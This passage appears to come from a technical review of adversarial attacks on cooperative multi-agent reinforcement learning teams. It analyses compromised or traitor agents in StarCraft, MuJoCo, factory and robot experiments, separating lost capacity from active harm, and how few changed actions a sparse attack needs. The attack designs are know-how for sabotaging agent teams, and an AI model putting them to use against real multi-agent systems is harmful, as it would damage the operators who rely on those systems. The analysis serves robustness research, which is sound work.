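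Because $\bar p^{\,j}_t$ averages over all the actions the attacker might take, the prediction in the bonus is the same whichever action it takes at that step. An action therefore earns a higher bonus mainly by leading to later situations in which the teammates are likely to take their target actions. This suits an attack that draws units out of position better than one that relies on a single well-timed feint.

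Li and colleagues prove that the value estimates of both learners converge, but the proofs apply to finite tables and assume the other learner's policy is fixed. In the experiments, two neural networks change together, so the proofs do not guarantee that the attacker has found the worst possible policy.

### Results in StarCraft and MuJoCo

Li and colleagues trained the loyal teams with MAPPO and tested the attack on six StarCraft maps and six multi-agent MuJoCo tasks. The attacker earns reward in StarCraft for losses on its own side and for keeping enemy losses low, and in MuJoCo for reducing the robot's forward speed. They ran every method with five random seeds. The attacker always controlled the first agent, so on a map with several kinds of unit, the result applies to whichever kind comes first.

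Adversarial minority influence did better than the other methods in 10 of the 12 tasks. Those methods were the plain method, two refinements of it from two-player contests, and the group attack by Zan and colleagues, reworked to choose actions instead of altering observations. A lead in ten tasks is unlikely to be luck, but the comparison may slightly favour the new attack because Li and colleagues tuned each method's own settings. The weight $\lambda$ takes three values across the StarCraft tasks and four across the MuJoCo tasks, while the plain method has no such setting to adjust.

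The results are training curves of the attacker's reward. They show how the attacks rank, but not how many games a team still won. In the adaptive-perturbation study described above, QMIX teams under this attack still won 17 to 39% of their StarCraft games.

Part of the attacker's StarCraft reward is also unrelated to influence. In one illustrated battle, the compromised Marine finally moved close to the enemy and died, which counts in its reward as a loss for its own side. Any unit under hostile control can do that without misleading anyone.

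Li and colleagues tested the two design choices on the StarCraft map 3s5z_vs_3s6z and on HalfCheetah with one agent per joint. Removing the oracle's targets or restoring the dropped entropy term weakened the attack on both tasks. On HalfCheetah, the version with the entropy term did worse than the plain method. A bonus for ordinary mutual information was usually worse than no bonus, and increasing its weight weakened the attack further. This is consistent with the argument that rewarding mutual information trains an attacker to fit in, although the evidence comes from only two tasks.

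The attack worked best when the influence bonus had a weight of 0.1 on the StarCraft map and 1 on HalfCheetah, and larger weights did not improve it further. Li and colleagues suggest that a large bonus makes training unstable and magnifies the prediction network's errors. A large bonus may also lead the attacker to seek influence even when doing so does not hurt the team.

An attacker who directly controls one agent may still do little damage. Pham and colleagues' adversarial policy, for example, was weak in the three-agent particle task. A particle can only get in the way, neglect its own task or mislead the agents that can see it, whereas a joint controlled by an attacker in MuJoCo disturbs the others whether or not they react to it.

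### How the Marines lost their coordination

To see how the attack works, Li and colleagues examined a battle on 10m_vs_11m. They describe two failures.

The loyal Marines arrived late, and some turned back or took a detour under the attacker's influence, which split the team in two. The Marines who arrived first faced the full enemy force and died while the others were still out of range. The enemy then concentrated its fire on the rest.

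In the attacked battle, the loyal Marines also spread their shots over the enemies with no common target. A team does best when several Marines shoot at the same enemy until it dies, because wounded enemies keep shooting.

The oracle's target actions match both failures. At the start of the battle, it proposed that Marines 3 and 7 move north instead of straight east towards the enemy, and that Marine 9 move west or stand still. Once the shooting began, it proposed that the three marines attack different enemies. It usually chose a single action for Marines 3 and 9, who responded more to the attacker. For Marine 7, who responded less, it spread its proposals over several actions, so almost any action other than the best one would serve the attacker.

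Marines don't always take the action proposed for them. Marine 9 went east, contrary to its target, so the late arrival doesn't mean that every teammate followed its target. Li and colleagues also don't count how often Marines arrive late or scatter their shots over many battles, with and without the attack. The description makes it plausible that the attacker broke up the team's coordination, but it can't show how often this happens.

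Li and colleagues observed a similar lure in their Byzantine-robustness paper, on a map where four Marines fight three enemies. One of the four is compromised, which leaves three loyal Marines. In a team trained with MADDPG, the compromised Marine moved down the map and drew two of the loyal ones with it, leaving the last to fight all three enemies alone.

Another team in the same study had trained against takeovers, but without estimating which teammate was compromised. When the compromised agent advanced towards the enemy, two Marines at half health seemed to expect its help. They stepped back to draw the enemy after them, which is useful when a healthy ally steps in. The compromised agent did not help, and the enemy killed a badly wounded teammate that the two Marines had left exposed. The researchers inferred the Marines' expectation from the replay, since the network contains no explicit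 statement of such a belief.

### Ten physical robots

Li and colleagues also tried the minority-influence attack on ten small wheeled robots, called e-puck2s, that had learned to find one another and gather indoors. The team and the attacker trained in simulation, then ran on the robots with their policies fixed. The attacker's reward was the distance between the robots. The researchers ran ten physical trials of each attack method.

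The minority-influence attack earned an average of 5.43 more reward than the best competing method, and its advantage over each competitor was statistically significant at the 5% level. Li and colleagues believe they were the first to test an adversarial policy on physical robots. They published the peer-reviewed version of the paper in *Neural Networks* in November 2025.

Photographs of the final positions in one set of trials show that the higher reward corresponded to the loss of one loyal robot. Under the competing attacks, the compromised robot drove away and the nine loyal robots gathered normally. Under the minority-influence attack, one loyal robot joined the attacker and the other eight still gathered.

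The choice of reward makes this difference look large. Ten robots form 45 pairs. An attacker that leaves alone separates nine pairs. If one robot goes with it, each of the two is far from the other eight, which separates 16 pairs. A reward that sums the distances between all pairs could therefore rise by more than three-quarters because one more robot left. An even split would separate 25 pairs.

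The trials show that an attacker trained in simulation can use its movements alone to mislead a real robot. This should be relatively easy in the gathering task, since each robot's job is to approach other robots and the attacker is one of them.

### Adding a traitor to an intact team

In all the takeovers above, the attacker replaces a member, so the team is one agent short from the start. Chen and colleagues instead add hostile Marines to a complete team. They trained six Marines to beat six enemies and eight to beat eight, then placed one, two or three extra Marines on the team's side and trained those against the fixed team. The six-Marine teams trained with QMIX, VDN and MAPPO had won almost every game without the extra Marines, so an extra Marine that merely deserts doesn't deprive the team of anything it needed.

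The traitors can't shoot their own side, but units in StarCraft take up space, so the traitors can push loyal Marines out of formation by colliding with them. Chen and colleagues reward the traitors for moving the loyal Marines into unfamiliar positions, and measure unfamiliarity with a method called random network distillation. A network with fixed random weights turns the loyal Marines' coordinates into a list of numbers, and a second network is trained to reproduce that list. The second network's error is low for positions that came up often in training and high for new ones, so it serves as a novelty score. Chen and colleagues first train this network on games in which the traitors move at random, so that the traitors get little reward for displacements that random movement would cause anyway.

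A reward for novelty could distract the traitors from making the team lose. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues reward changes in the novelty score $\Phi$ instead of the score itself:

$$F_t=\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t),\qquad \sum_t\gamma^tF_t=-\Phi(s_0),$$

with the score at the end of the game set to zero. The sum on the right depends only on the starting position, because every later score is added once and subtracted once. Suppose that the score goes from 2 to 5 to 3 before the game ends, and that $\gamma=1$. The bonuses are +3, −2 and −3, which add up to −2, the negative of the starting score. Any other path from the same start gives the same total, so the bonus can't change which traitor policy is best. It only makes a good policy easier to find.

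The published algorithm meets this condition only approximately, because it updates the novelty network after every step and a position's score can change slightly between being added and being subtracted. If the approximation is good, any extra damage over the plain method shows that plain training had not found the worst attack available to it.

Chen and colleagues compared their traitors with idle traitors, randomly moving traitors and traitors that used the plain method, in five runs each. When one traitor was added to the six-Marine team, their traitor lowered the win rate more than the alternatives did for all three training algorithms. The win rate fell further with more traitors, and the advantage over the plain method was clearest with two or three. Chen and colleagues plot the win rates but don't give exact figures, so their results can't be compared precisely with those for a replaced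 team member.

The traitors ran into the loyal Marines at the start of the battle and then moved back and forth at the edge of their sight. Traitors that received the novelty score directly, without the correction, stayed near the centre of the map and changed the loyal Marines' movements less. Chen and colleagues think that the collisions create situations the team never met in training, after which the enemy defeats its members one by one. A simpler explanation may be that a Marine pushed aside by a traitor reaches the fight late, even if its policy handles the new position well. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

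Chen and colleagues present the attack as more realistic than those that need full access to the victims. But as in other takeovers, the attacker must practice against the team's own policy, and the novelty score uses the position of every loyal Marine.

### Blocking the way in a factory

*Learning and Testing Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Phan, Gabor and colleagues, 2020) simulates a factory where one agent can obstruct its team even more directly, by standing still in another agent's way. Four or eight agents travel on conveyor belts around a five-by-five grid of machines, and they can share a position only at certain hubs. Each agent has four tasks to complete at particular machines before it leaves through the exit.

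The attackers, which Phan and colleagues call antagonists, replace a quarter, half or three-quarters of the team. Antagonists and cooperative agents learn at the same time, so the antagonists don't train against one fixed team. Each then faces opponents from other training runs, which tests whether the antagonists can obstruct unfamiliar teams. An antagonist that had trained against a particular team could do more harm to it.

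Performance is the share of loyal agents that finish their tasks and leave, so the replaced agents' unfinished tasks don't lower it. Teams trained with QMIX and without antagonists kept this share above one half when antagonists made up at most half of the agents. When antagonists made up three-quarters, the share never exceeded one half. Only the four-agent factory with a quarter of the team replaced has a single compromised agent, and most of the loyal agents there still finished.

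Phan and colleagues also conclude that trained antagonists expose weaknesses more reliably than agents that act at random. Averaged over differently trained teams, the most successful antagonists kept loyal agents from finishing in 67% of cases with four agents and 71% with eight, while random agents had the lowest rates. But the random agents made up only half of the team and the trained antagonists at least three-quarters, so part of the difference may come from their number. Some of the failures were also not caused by an attacker, because one of the training methods never produced a working eight-agent team.

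A year later, the same group extended the factory to 16 agents. Phan, Belzner and colleagues (2021) point out in *Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition* that a single antagonist in the four-agent version can keep the others out of the factory by staying on the entry path. It doesn't have to mislead anyone, and even a perfectly trained teammate couldn't get in without another route.

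The study also includes a predator–prey game on a grid. A predator captures prey by moving onto its square while another predator is within sight, so a compromised predator can do harm by staying away when a partner needs it. Phan and colleagues trained teams in both tasks with several standard methods and recorded the teams' worst result across tests with unfamiliar cooperative agents and antagonists.

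In the factory, the standard methods did much worse in the worst case with 16 agents than with four. Phan and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a larger team has more members to make up for a failure. But the comparison keeps the proportion of antagonists the same. The smallest attack replaces one agent in the team of four and four in the team of 16, so the result does not show that one compromised agent is more dangerous in a larger team.

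When several attackers work together, they also have to learn to cooperate. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 paper on systems with more than two parties, uses QMIX to train its adversarial agents jointly. Many of the attacked teams use the same algorithm. Only the adversarial agents change their policies during the attack. They are neutral parties outside the target team, so they have to harm it without controlling any of its members.

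## Lost member or misled teammates

An attacker who takes over one agent deprives the team of that agent's work and can also use the agent to disturb its teammates. A drop in the win rate combines both effects. If the lost work explains most of the drop, an agent that breaks down is nearly as dangerous as one trained to attack, and a spare agent would be a good defence. If the team loses mainly because teammates react badly to the compromised agent, a spare may help very little.

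### Five conditions to compare

To separate the effects, an experimenter has to test the same trained team with the same agent in several conditions.

| Condition | What the compromised agent does | What the condition adds |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | Takes no part in the game | Only the agent's absence |
| Idle | Stays in the game but does nothing | A body that can block teammates, draw fire and appear in their observations |
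| Random | Picks any available action by chance | Erratic behaviour with no aim |
| Lowest-valued action | Takes the action that its own network rates worst | Consistently bad play, with no training by the attacker |
| Optimised | Follows a policy trained to minimise the team's reward | Deliberate harm |

Removing the agent is the cleanest control, but Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL*, note that few simulators allow this during a run. *Collective eXplainable AI* (2021) therefore tried three substitutes for a missing agent: an idle action, a random action and a random teammate's action. According to Mahjoub and colleagues, the idle action gave the most accurate estimate of the agent's Shapley value, its average contribution over all subsets of the team. In SMAC, only dead units can take the "no-op" action,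 as *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* explains, so an idle living unit has to use "stop". A stopped unit in StarCraft II normally shoots at enemies within range, so the experimenter must prevent this.

The choice of agent also matters. On one map with mixed unit types, Mahjoub and colleagues found that even units of the same type differed in how much they contributed. If an experiment removes one Marine but gives the attacker control of a different one, researchers could mistake this difference for the effect of the attack.

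Even removal doesn't isolate the loss of a useful member, because the others still follow policies that they learned in a full team. A comparison with a team trained from the start with one member fewer splits the damage into three parts:

$$J_n-J_{\text{attack}}=\underbrace{(J_n-J_{n-1})}_{\text{lost capacity}}+\underbrace{(J_{n-1}-J_{\text{removed}})}_{\text{poor adjustment}}+\underbrace{(J_{\text{removed}}-J_{\text{attack}})}_{\text{active harm}}.$$

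$J_n$ is the full team's expected reward, and $J_{n-1}$ is the smaller team's in the same task. $J_{\text{removed}}$ is the full team's reward after it loses the member, and $J_{\text{attack}}$ is its reward under attack. Active harm includes misleading teammates and physically obstructing them. Active harm can be negative, since an idle soldier who draws enemy fire may be more useful than an absent one.

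*Coach-Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives an almost pure example of poor adjustment. Two agents on a ten-by-ten grid have 20 steps to touch two buttons, and each agent sees only its own position. When one agent freezes, its QMIX-trained partner touches the nearer button and then wanders. The partner can't see the frozen agent, so nothing has misled it. One agent can also complete the task alone, since an agent that had trained with crashes touched both buttons.

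### Direct control of one Stalker

Lin and colleagues tested random, lowest-valued and optimised actions by controlling their Stalker directly on 2s3z, with 500 games per method.

| How the Stalker acts | Average reward | Team win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained policy, no attack | 20.00 | 99.80% |
| Random | 11.10 | 3.40% |
| Lowest team value, $Q_{tot}$ | 10.58 | 1.41% |
| Lowest own value, $Q_i$ | 10.52 | 1.00% |
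| Optimised | 9.39 | 0% |
| Optimised, with the penalty for hard-to-induce actions | 9.35 | 0% |

In this setting, random actions produce about 97% of the fall in win rate that the optimised policy does, and 84% of the fall in reward, so most of the collapse does not depend on an optimised attack.

The two rows for lowest-valued actions also give a rough idea of the noise in these averages. Under QMIX's monotonic restriction, the action with the lowest $Q_i$ should also give the lowest $Q_{tot}$, apart from ties, so the two rules should behave almost identically. Their rewards differ by only 0.06. The gap of 1.13 between lowest-valued and optimised actions is much larger, so it is probably not just noise.

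Under the lowest-value rules, the Stalker walked out of the enemy's sight and stayed hidden, so it was still alive after its team had lost. This was close to removing it from the team, except that its teammates could see it leave. Under the optimised policy, the Stalker also hid at first, but it approached the enemy and died when its team was almost defeated. Lin and colleagues sometimes saw it lure teammates away, which might explain part of the extra loss of reward, but they don't report how often this happened.

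That additional loss equals about 58 points before scaling, a little over a third of the damage needed to kill a Zealot. The win rate could hardly fall further, because desertion alone already brings it down to 1%. An attack that misleads teammates would be easier to recognise on a map where the team still wins perhaps half its games without the compromised member. The experiment also doesn't test the team with a Stalker removed or idle, or a team trained with four units, so it can't separate lost capacity from poor adjustment.

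### What a missing fighter should cost

A simple model of combat, Lanchester's square law, gives an idea of how much one missing fighter should matter. The engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed it during the First World War for battles in which everyone can shoot at everyone else. If the two sides have $A$ and $B$ equal units, each side loses units at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it:

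$$\frac{dA}{dt}=-kB,\qquad \frac{dB}{dt}=-kA.$$

Both $A^2$ and $B^2$ then fall at the rate $2kAB$, so the difference $B^2-A^2$ stays constant. When four units fight five, the difference is 25 − 16 = 9, so three enemies are left when all four units are dead. When 24 fight 25, the difference is 625 − 576 = 49, so seven enemies are left. In general, when $n-1$ units fight $n$ enemies to the death, $\sqrt{2n-1}$ enemies survive.

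The smaller side loses in every case, but in a large battle a slight advantage in skill would reverse the result. The smaller side wins when each of its units is more than $n^2/(n-1)^2$ times as effective as an enemy unit.

| Battle | Enemies left if units are equal | Share of enemies left | Advantage per unit needed to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 against 3 | 2.2 | 75% | 2.25 |
| 4 against 5 | 3.0 | 60% | 1.56 |
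| 7 against 8 | 3.9 | 48% | 1.31 |
| 10 against 11 | 4.6 | 42% | 1.21 |
| 24 against 25 | 7.0 | 28% | 1.09 |

The law therefore predicts that losing one member will hurt a team badly in a small, even fight but only a little in a large one, so the attacks on 25-Marine teams in the next section are a useful comparison.

The result on 2s3z is compatible with this prediction. A reward of 10.52 means the four loyal units destroyed about 65% of the enemy, more than the 40% the law predicts for equal units. An advantage of about 1.4 per unit would produce that result but fall short of the 1.56 needed to win. The calculation is rough because shields recover and the units are not equal.

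StarCraft breaks several of the law's assumptions. Zealots have to reach an enemy before they can hit it, and in a large group of Marines some are out of range. Skilled play also changes how many units can fire. *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that the Marines on the flanks were important in a battle that 27 Marines won against 30. They spread out into a half-circle, which let more of the team shoot and dispersed the enemy's fire.

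The law also assumes that the whole team fights at once, which an attacker can prevent by making teammates arrive late. If ten Marines fight eleven in two separate groups of five, the squares of their numbers total 25 + 25 = 50 instead of 100. To match the eleven, they would need an advantage of 2.42 per unit, compared with 1.21 if they fought together. Splitting the loyal team can therefore weaken it far more than losing one member.

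### Ten Marines against eleven, with and without a traitor

Guo and colleagues offer the best-known evidence that a traitor does more harm than its absence would. On the 10m_vs_11m map, ten trained Marines beat eleven scripted ones almost every time. Guo and colleagues modified the map to give each side eleven Marines and let an attacker control one of the trained team's Marines. The team still had ten loyal Marines, but it won only two of 32 games when trained with QMIX and none when trained with MAPPO. The researchers conclude that the traitor affects its teammates' decisions. In the replays, it hid behind the team while the others attacked, then moved forward to be killed after they had died.

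Guo and colleagues' results without an attack support them. Suppose a full team of $n$ Marines finishes an even battle with the strength of $S$ healthy Marines. By the square law, it would still win with one member fewer if $S^2>2n-1$, or $S>4.6$ for a team of eleven. The QMIX team finished with nine living Marines on average and the MAPPO team with 8.2. Unless the survivors had lost about half their health, ten equally skilled Marines should have won.

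The rewards also suggest that the attacked MAPPO team coordinated its fire badly. SMAC adds 10 points per kill and 200 for victory to the points for damage, so defeating eleven enemy Marines with 45 health each is worth 805 points before scaling. The team earned a scaled reward of 10.53, or about 424 points, of which its 6.31 kills account for 347. The other 77 points came from damage to enemies that survived. If the team had always concentrated its fire on one enemy until it died, that damage would have been less than 45 points. But the team may scatter its shots in any losing battle, and Guo and colleagues don't report a comparable defeat without a traitor.

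The comparison has a more serious weakness, because the two teams trained for different battles. The ten had to learn to win while outnumbered, while the eleven learned in an even fight, where cruder tactics may be enough. The eleven might therefore lose to eleven enemies if one Marine were simply removed. The square-law estimate doesn't resolve this problem, because it assumes that the remaining ten fight as well as before.

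Zhao and colleagues describe a team with this problem. Eight Stalkers trained with QMIX against three Stalkers and five Zealots learned to attack continuously, which works when none of them crashes. When one does crash, they would do better to split up, with some drawing off the slower Zealots while the rest kill the enemy Stalkers. Zhao and colleagues argue that once an easy way to win exists, training gives the agents little incentive to find a better one.

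To settle the question, an experimenter could take several independently trained teams of eleven, remove one Marine from each before the first step, and play a few hundred games with each team. If the remaining ten still won nine games in ten, the traitor must have done active harm. If they won one in twenty, the traitor would add little to the loss of a member. Comparing them with a team trained as ten on the same map would show whether the loss came from missing firepower or from poor adjustment to a missing teammate. Replacing the traitor with a Marine that stands idle or acts at random would show how much depends on the traitor's physical presence.

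The experiment with hostile Marines in CuDA2 avoids this problem, because its teams kept every member they had trained with.

### Units that crash

Zhao and colleagues also measured how teams perform when members fail by chance. At the start of each game, each agent crashed independently with the same probability. A crashed StarCraft unit acted at random until the game ended. The win rates below are for QMIX teams trained without crashes, averaged over five training runs with 128 test games per model.

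Many of these games contain no crash at all. With eight agents and a crash rate of 0.10, all eight work normally in $0.9^8$, or 43%, of games. For a team of $n$ agents and a crash rate $\alpha$, the published win rate is therefore a mixture:

$$W(\alpha)=(1-\alpha)^n\,w_0+\big[1-(1-\alpha)^n\big]\,w_c,$$

where $w_0$ is the win rate without a crash and $w_c$ the win rate with at least one. The estimates in the last two columns come from solving this equation for the results at 0.01 and 0.10.

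| Map | Crash rate 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | Estimated win rate, no crash | Estimated win rate, at least one crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s_vs_5z | 67.0% | 61.9% | 56.9% | 68% | 26% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s5z | 85.3% | 64.8% | 43.6% | 92% | 7% |
| 8m_vs_5z | 94.1% | 82.3% | 71.6% | 98% | 52% |
| 8s_vs_3s5z | 88.6% | 75.8% | 68.6% | 92% | 51% |

The estimates treat games with one crash and games with several as equivalent, and the results vary between training runs, with standard deviations of up to 16 points. Even so, the estimates predict the win rates at 0.05 to within about two points on every map.

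In the even battle with eight units on each side, random failures reduced the win rate from about 92% to 7%. Lin and colleagues found a similar result with one random Stalker in a team of five. Zhao and colleagues designed the last two maps to give the team a margin of strength, so that a crash wouldn't make the battle much harder. The teams still lost about half the games in which a crash occurred.

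Missing firepower can't explain all of that loss. Zhao and colleagues also trained teams with crashes, raising the crash rate when the team did well and lowering it when it did badly. By the same calculation, these teams win about 70% of 8m_vs_5z games in which at least one Marine crashes, compared with 52% for the ordinary teams. The win rate without a crash hardly changes. On 8s_vs_3s5z, however, this training made almost no difference to the estimate for games with a crash.

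One replay suggests that one agent's crash can disrupt a teammate. Marines can beat Zealots by taking turns to shoot and draw the enemy towards them. When one Marine crashed and began to act at random, a second Marine, which was working normally, also stopped acting sensibly. The crashed Marine had no goal, so a teammate can be misled even when no attacker intends it. Zhao and colleagues show only this case and don't count how often it happens.

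### Disabling one agent in other tasks

Few later experiments isolate the loss of one member, but Shi, Pei and colleagues (2024) come close in *Towards Fault Tolerance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained three pursuers with MADDPG to catch a fleeing target within 35 steps, then disabled one at step 5 so that it could no longer move, observe or communicate. The share of completed tasks fell from 0.872 to 0.382. In one illustrated episode, the other two reached the target but hovered near it until it escaped.

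Two working pursuers can do much better than this. A team that Shi and colleagues trained with faults completed 78.9% of its tasks when a pursuer failed at step 5. If the two tests are comparable, poor adjustment caused roughly four-fifths of the ordinary team's loss. That share is uncertain because the fault-trained team also used a different network, designed to shift attention away from a failed agent, and may have faced a slightly different version of the task.

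Training with smaller teams may be enough to prevent much of this loss. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes* (2026) trained drones in teams of varying size, and the teams maintained their performance when members failed during a mission. Adding failures to the training did not consistently improve the results.

In *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue that one failure does disproportionate harm in a small team, where nobody else can take over the work. They trained QMIX teams against malfunctions that struck at carefully chosen moments. In tests with faults, this training raised the final return by 114.9% in battles with three Marines a side and by 9.3% with eight a side. The difference fits the square law's prediction for small teams, although it measures the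 benefit of the training, not the damage from the faults.

Active harm remains the hardest part to measure. Li and colleagues built their minority-influence attack to mislead teammates, but they compared it with other attacks, not with an absent member. *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026) uses a more suitable design, which traces how a failure spreads from one agent to the others. It compares the effects of forcing the same bad action when the agent's influence on a teammate is strong and when it is weak. The agent does equally bad work in both cases, so a difference in the teammate's later behaviour would point to influence, provided the action itself mattered equally at both moments.

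## How few time steps and how few agents an attack needs

Most of the attacks described so far interfere at every time step. This would be risky against a real team, because operators soon replace a machine that constantly fails. Hu and Zhang (2022), in *Sparse Adversarial Attack in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore asked how much damage an attacker can do by changing only a few actions and letting the compromised agents play as trained the rest of the time. On some StarCraft maps, changing about four actions by one unit made the team lose almost every game. On others, the attacker had to control several units or interfere for most of the game.

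### Charging the attacker for each changed action

The attacker controls a set $K$ of agents, fixed in advance. Let $\bar u^i_t$ be the action that agent $i$'s trained policy would take at step $t$, and $u^i_t$ the action it actually takes. The attacker looks for

$$\min\ \mathbb E\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,\mathbf u_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i\in K}\sum_t \mathbf 1[u^i_t\neq\bar u^i_t]\le N.$$

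The indicator $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 when the attacker changes an action and 0 when it doesn't, so $N$ caps the number of changed actions.

Nobody knows in advance which values of $N$ are interesting, and each would need its own training run. Hu and Zhang therefore replace the cap with a price $\lambda$ per changed action. The attacker's reward becomes

$$r'_t=-r_t-\lambda\sum_{i\in K}\mathbf 1[u^i_t\neq\bar u^i_t].$$

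On SMAC's usual scale, where a perfect game earns 20 points, with $\lambda=1$ the attacker gains from a change only if it lowers the team's score by more than about one point over the rest of the game. Raising $\lambda$ makes changes less frequent, but it controls their average number rather than the number in any single game.

At each step of a practice game, the trained networks pick every agent's usual action. The attacker's network picks its own actions for the agents in $K$, sometimes at random to explore, while the loyal teammates take their usual actions. The training program then compares the attacker's choices with the usual actions, subtracts $\lambda$ for every difference and stores the result. The attacker's network learns from these records with QMIX, which uses the full state during training even with only one compromised agent.

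The attacker can always keep the usual action, so a single policy learns both when to attack and which action to take. The attacker needs the compromised agents' networks to tell whether an action differs from the usual one, but it needs the loyal teammates only to train against.

### Why the most confident moment can be the wrong one to strike

Earlier sparse attacks on single agents used simpler rules. One converts the agent's action values into probabilities and attacks whenever the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities exceeds a threshold. The idea is that a step where the agent strongly prefers one action is probably important.

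Hu and Zhang use a game tree to show that this rule can miss the worst attack. In the three-step version below, one agent chooses 0 or 1 three times and receives its reward at the end. The rewards of 50, 49, 48 and −100 come from their example, and the others are filled in from the range they allow, 0 to 47.

| Actions | 0,0,0 | 0,0,1 | 0,1,0 | 0,1,1 | 1,0,0 | 1,0,1 | 1,1,0 | 1,1,1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
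| Reward | 50 | 40 | −100 | 49 | 48 | 40 | 30 | 20 |

Without an attack, the agent plays 0,0,0 and earns 50. Suppose an attacker may change two of its actions. The agent values each action at the most it could still earn after taking it. At the first step, it values action 0 at 50 and action 1 at 48. At the second step, after a 0, the values are 50 and 49. The agent therefore seems more confident at the first step, where the gap between the two actions' probabilities is 0.76, than at the second, where it is 0.46.

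Any threshold low enough to trigger a change at the second step also triggers one at the first. That first change moves the game onto the branch that starts with 1, where the attacker can use its one remaining change to lower the reward to 30 but no further.

The best attack leaves the first action alone, changes the second from 0 to 1, and then changes the last action too, so the agent gets −100. Judged by the values at the second step, the change there looks almost harmless, because the agent could still earn 49 by playing 1 at the last step. Those values assume good play from the next step on. The same assumption undermined the direct gradient attack on the Stalker.

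It also causes trouble for an attacker that learns when to attack but always forces the lowest-valued action. In Hu and Zhang's second example, the agent has three actions worth 50, 49 and 48, and the hidden −100 follows the action worth 49. This attacker always forces the action worth 48, so it never reaches the −100.

### Attacks on one agent

These trees prove that the rules can fail, but not that they fail often. Hu and Zhang tested the rules on SMAC maps where QMIX teams usually win, avoiding harder maps where they expected an attack to be easier. They played 1,000 games for each result.

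The table compares their trained attack with two random attacks. Both random attacks target the same unit with a fixed probability at each step, but one forces a random action and the other forces the lowest-valued action.

| Map and attacked unit | Win rate, no attack | Win rate, trained attack | Changed actions and game length | Rate of random strikes | Win rate, random action | Win rate, lowest-valued action |
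|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m, a Marine | 97.2% | 0% | 4.3 of 23 | 20% | 85.3% | 48.6% |
| 8m, a Marine | 87.9% | 0.1–0.2% | 5–7 of 27 | 25% | 71.4% | 33.7% |
| 1c3s5z, the Colossus | 99.5% | 0–0.1% | 4 of 45 | 10% | 96.8% | 94.7% |
| 2s3z, probably a Stalker | 97.5% | 0.4–0.5% | 11 of 120 | 10% | 97.1% | 91.1% |
| so_many_baneling, a Zealot | 95.0% | 6.6–8.4% | 4.7 of 24 | 25% | 89.8% | 87.1% |
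| 3s_vs_4z, a Stalker | 90.8% | 46–49% | 20–24 of 163–175 | 15% | 90.5% | 87.2% |

The clearest result is on 1c3s5z, where a random attack at a rate of 10% strikes the Colossus about as often as the trained attack does, yet the team still wins at least 94% of its games. The trained attack's damage must therefore come from when it strikes and what it makes the Colossus do. On 3m, by contrast, forcing the lowest-valued action at random moments halves the win rate.

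The comparison on 2s3z is less even. Games under the trained attack lasted almost exactly 120 steps, SMAC's time limit on that map, so the team usually ran out of time with units still alive. When Hu and Zhang attacked a different unit on the same map, games lasted 44 to 50 steps. If games under random attack were about that short, a random attack at a 10% rate would have made around five strikes, against eleven for the trained attack.

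On 3s_vs_4z, the team still won almost half its games under the strongest attack. With a higher penalty per change, the attacker attacked 9 to 16 times and the team won 57 to 60% of its games.

Learning the timing helped on most maps, as expected from the game tree. On 1c3s5z, the threshold rule attacked the Colossus about six times per game, and the team still won 45.7% of games. Learning which action to force helped less consistently. An attacker that learned only the timing and always forced the lowest-valued action did about as well as the full method on 3m and 8m, but the team still won 53.6% of games against it on so_many_baneling and 78.6% on 3s_vs_4z. On bane_vs_bane, where each side has 24 units, attacking one unit with either the full method or the threshold rule lowered the team's win rate from 84% to about 80%.

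Random interference sometimes seemed to help the team. When two Marines on 8m took random actions at 15% of steps, the team won 97.6% of its games, almost ten points more than without an attack. On bane_vs_bane, the team won 90 to 92% of its games under random attacks on several units. Each figure comes from 1,000 games, so luck in individual battles is unlikely to explain these results. Occasional random actions may interrupt recurring mistakes in the trained policies, or the figures may come from different trained teams.

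Hu and Zhang trained each attack five times from different random starts, then discarded the runs with the highest and lowest win rates. The ranges above therefore cover only the middle three runs and make the training look more stable than it was. If the attacker learned nothing useful in one run, that run would be left out. The strongest attack is also left out, although a real attacker could train five policies and use the best one. Hu and Zhang give a single unattacked win rate per map, so the random starts probably varied the attacker and not the team under attack.

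They also chose $\lambda$ separately for each map, looking for values that clearly lowered the win rate. The results show how sparse a successful attack can be on a given map, but not how much damage the same attack budget would do on different maps.

### Where one agent is not enough

On 1c3s5z, attacking a single Stalker or Zealot did much less damage than attacking the Colossus. When an attack changed about ten of one Zealot's 49 actions, the team still won almost 93% of its games. Even when the attacker changed more than 40 of them, the team won 77 to 80%. Attacking one Stalker gave similar results. Attacking a Stalker and a Zealot together for about 15 steps each lowered the win rate to 48 to 50%, and attacking both for most of the game lowered it to 25 to 30%.

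Hu and Zhang attribute the difference to the Colossus's larger contribution to the team. The sparse attack may also need only a few wrong moves to lead the team's most valuable unit into enemy fire and get it killed. Hu and Zhang don't describe replays that would confirm this.

Large teams withstood an attack on one ordinary unit much better. The 25m team won 98.4% of its games without an attack and 66 to 74% when the attacker changed one Marine's actions for most of the game. Forcing that Marine to take its lowest-valued action at every step lowered the win rate to 71.8%, so the trained attack did little more damage than this.

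The attacker did far more damage when it spread its attacks over several Marines. When three Marines were each attacked at less than 10% of steps, the team's win rate fell to about 44%. When five were each attacked at about 7% of steps, it fell to between 16 and 19%. When the same five Marines instead took random actions at the same rate, the win rate was 96.5%, and when they took their lowest-valued actions, it was 89.4%.

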